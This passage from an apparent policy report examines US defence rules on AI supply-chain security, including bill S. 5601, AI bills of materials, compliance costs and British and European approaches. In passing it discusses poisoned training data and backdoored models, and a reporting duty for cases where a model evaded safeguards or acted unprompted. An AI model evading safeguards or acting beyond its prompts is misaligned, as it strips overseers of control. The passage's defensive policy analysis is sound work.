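It is unclear whether the Department met the three deadlines. About three weeks before the last deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported that the Department still had to send Congress the August report. The Act requires the Department to send the update and the report to congressional committees but not to publish them, so a lack of public information about them is weak evidence that either is late.

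The framework itself may take much longer. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC started with a provision in the 2020 authorization act and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, an AI framework would arrive in about 2031. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the CMMC task force was still proposing short- and medium-term reforms in late October 2026. A finished AI extension of the programme therefore seems unlikely before 2031.

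The administration has mostly pushed for speed. The Washington Examiner notes that Trump's Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, promotes the use of AI in cyber defence and rejects a licensing system for AI development.

### Proposals in Congress

The drafts of the 2027 authorization act pay more attention to how AI behaves in service. In its summary of the bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee lists security standards for AI agents, testing requirements for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, and a central store of incident reports. A House Armed Services subcommittee drafted its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Brown calls it the first of its kind in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. Section 1512 of the House draft covers rapid deployment of models and is unrelated to section 1512 of the 2026 act. These are committee texts,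 so the final act may differ.

A central store of reports would speed up the response to a backdoor, because every unit could get the affected model's digest at once from a single report.

A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the largest AI suppliers to report on their security. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in defence AI contracts and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. A small firm with a $5 million contract for drone detectors would be exempt.

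Suppliers would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent tampering with weights. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that they would also have to disclose cases where a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities within seven days.

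The bill would require each supplier to certify at least every 90 days that its information is still accurate. This certification is a formal statement by the company, unlike a digest signed by a chip. The company could use it to warn the Department that an insider had accessed the weights at its office, which no check on the headquarters server would reveal. But the statement would not show which weights the server was running.

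### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and an AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, adds models and datasets. In 2024 the US Army asked industry how to produce an AI-BOM automatically for Project Linchpin, its AI development programme. The list was to cover the components needed to build, train, validate and configure a model, and the supply-chain relationships between them, according to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024). This was a request for information, so it did not oblige any supplier to provide an inventory.

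Two formats are in common use. SPDX is an international standard for software inventories, and *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) recounts how more than 90 contributors extended it to cover datasets and the products of successive training runs. They compared the result with regulations and with six industrial uses, which is a reasonable test of whether the format has the right fields, but not of whether suppliers will fill them in honestly. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and has covered machine-learning models since 2023. Both formats have fields for digests, so an inventory can identify an exact weights file.

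An inventory for the drone's detector might include these entries:

| Field | Entry | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Digest of the 100 MB file | Whether the delivered file matches |
| Starting model | Version 11 and its digest | Whether version 11 is the file listed, but not whether training began from it |
| Training data | One million road images and the digest of the dataset | Whether the dataset matches, if the supplier hands it over |
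| Labels | Made in March by a named company | Nothing from the files alone |
| Test result | 94% of vehicles found in 20,000 images | Whether a repeat of the test gives the same result |

If the contractor had also trained on images that it did not list, every entry would look the same, and a signature on the inventory would not reveal the omission. The buyer would need one of the methods for verifying training to detect the unlisted images.

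Like lineage records, the inventory is still useful for tracing poisoned data. If a military has 400 models and all its suppliers use the same format, a single search can find every model that lists a poisoned dataset. The search would miss any model whose maker left the dataset out, so the military should treat the number found as a minimum.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out minimum elements for these inventories, building on a shorter outline from the year before. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) proposes ways for policymakers to encourage vendors to supply an AI-BOM in the meantime.

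Congress has gone only a little further. ReversingLabs quotes a statement that any Department rule on software bills of materials "should also apply" to the AI it uses, develops or buys. The quoted sentence begins "We believe" and does not appear in section 1512 or 1513, so it probably comes from the explanatory statement that congressional leaders published with the bill on 10 December 2025. Such statements guide officials but do not create legal duties on their own. Even if the Department follows this one, suppliers will have to provide an AI inventory only where the Department already requires one for software.

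### Objections about cost, speed and secrecy

Small suppliers have the strongest complaint about cost. When the Department paused CMMC, it cited official estimates that an outside assessment costs a small business $593,800 and a self-assessment about $388,600. These estimates cover CMMC in general, because there was no AI requirement at the time. If an outside assessment for AI cost the same amount again, it would take up about 30% of a $2 million contract for detectors.

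Most of that money would pay for assessment and administration, because computing a digest or signing a manifest costs almost nothing. The Department could save small firms a good deal of money by checking signatures and digests with its own software and reserving outside assessors for claims that software cannot check. Section 1513 requires the Department to tailor the rules narrowly to each supplier's work. The Senate committee's bill would offer grants towards the cost of CMMC Level 2 certification.

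Short deadlines are a further difficulty. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper (Courtney, 2026), reports that Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 requires rapid adoption of AI, including a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, while the 2026 act adds security duties. If the Department has 30 days to field a new model and the supplier takes three weeks to compile an inventory, evaluators have nine days left for testing. The Army was right to ask about automation, because a training program that records its inputs as it runs can have the inventory ready when training ends.

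Secrecy is a harder problem. A complete AI-BOM would reveal which datasets a company bought and how it combined them, which competitors would like to know. An attacker could also use it to learn which library versions to study for flaws. A supplier could keep a dataset secret by listing only its digest, but if one website's images were found to be poisoned, an analyst could not tell from the digest whether the dataset included them.

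A better compromise would be to give the full inventory to a small cleared office and a shortened one to everyone else. The office could run the searches and warn affected units without naming the dataset. Suppliers would have to trust the office to keep their inventories from competitors. The office would also need strong protection, because an intruder could learn what the military's AI systems are built from.

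### British and European approaches

In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence issued a directive for its own AI work, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It is closer to the policy that section 1512 orders than to the contract rules in section 1513. It is broader than either section because it covers ethics, law and safety as well as security.

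Morgan Lewis suggests that an AI-BOM could help organisations meet some duties under the European Union's AI Act. The Act gives a European defence ministry little leverage, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The European Defence Agency's 2025 paper on trustworthiness recommends version control of code, models and datasets from an early stage. This advice is more specific about records than anything in sections 1512 and 1513, but it does not bind national governments. A developer could still rewrite its own version history, so a ministry that adopts the advice should protect that history in the same way as a lineage log.
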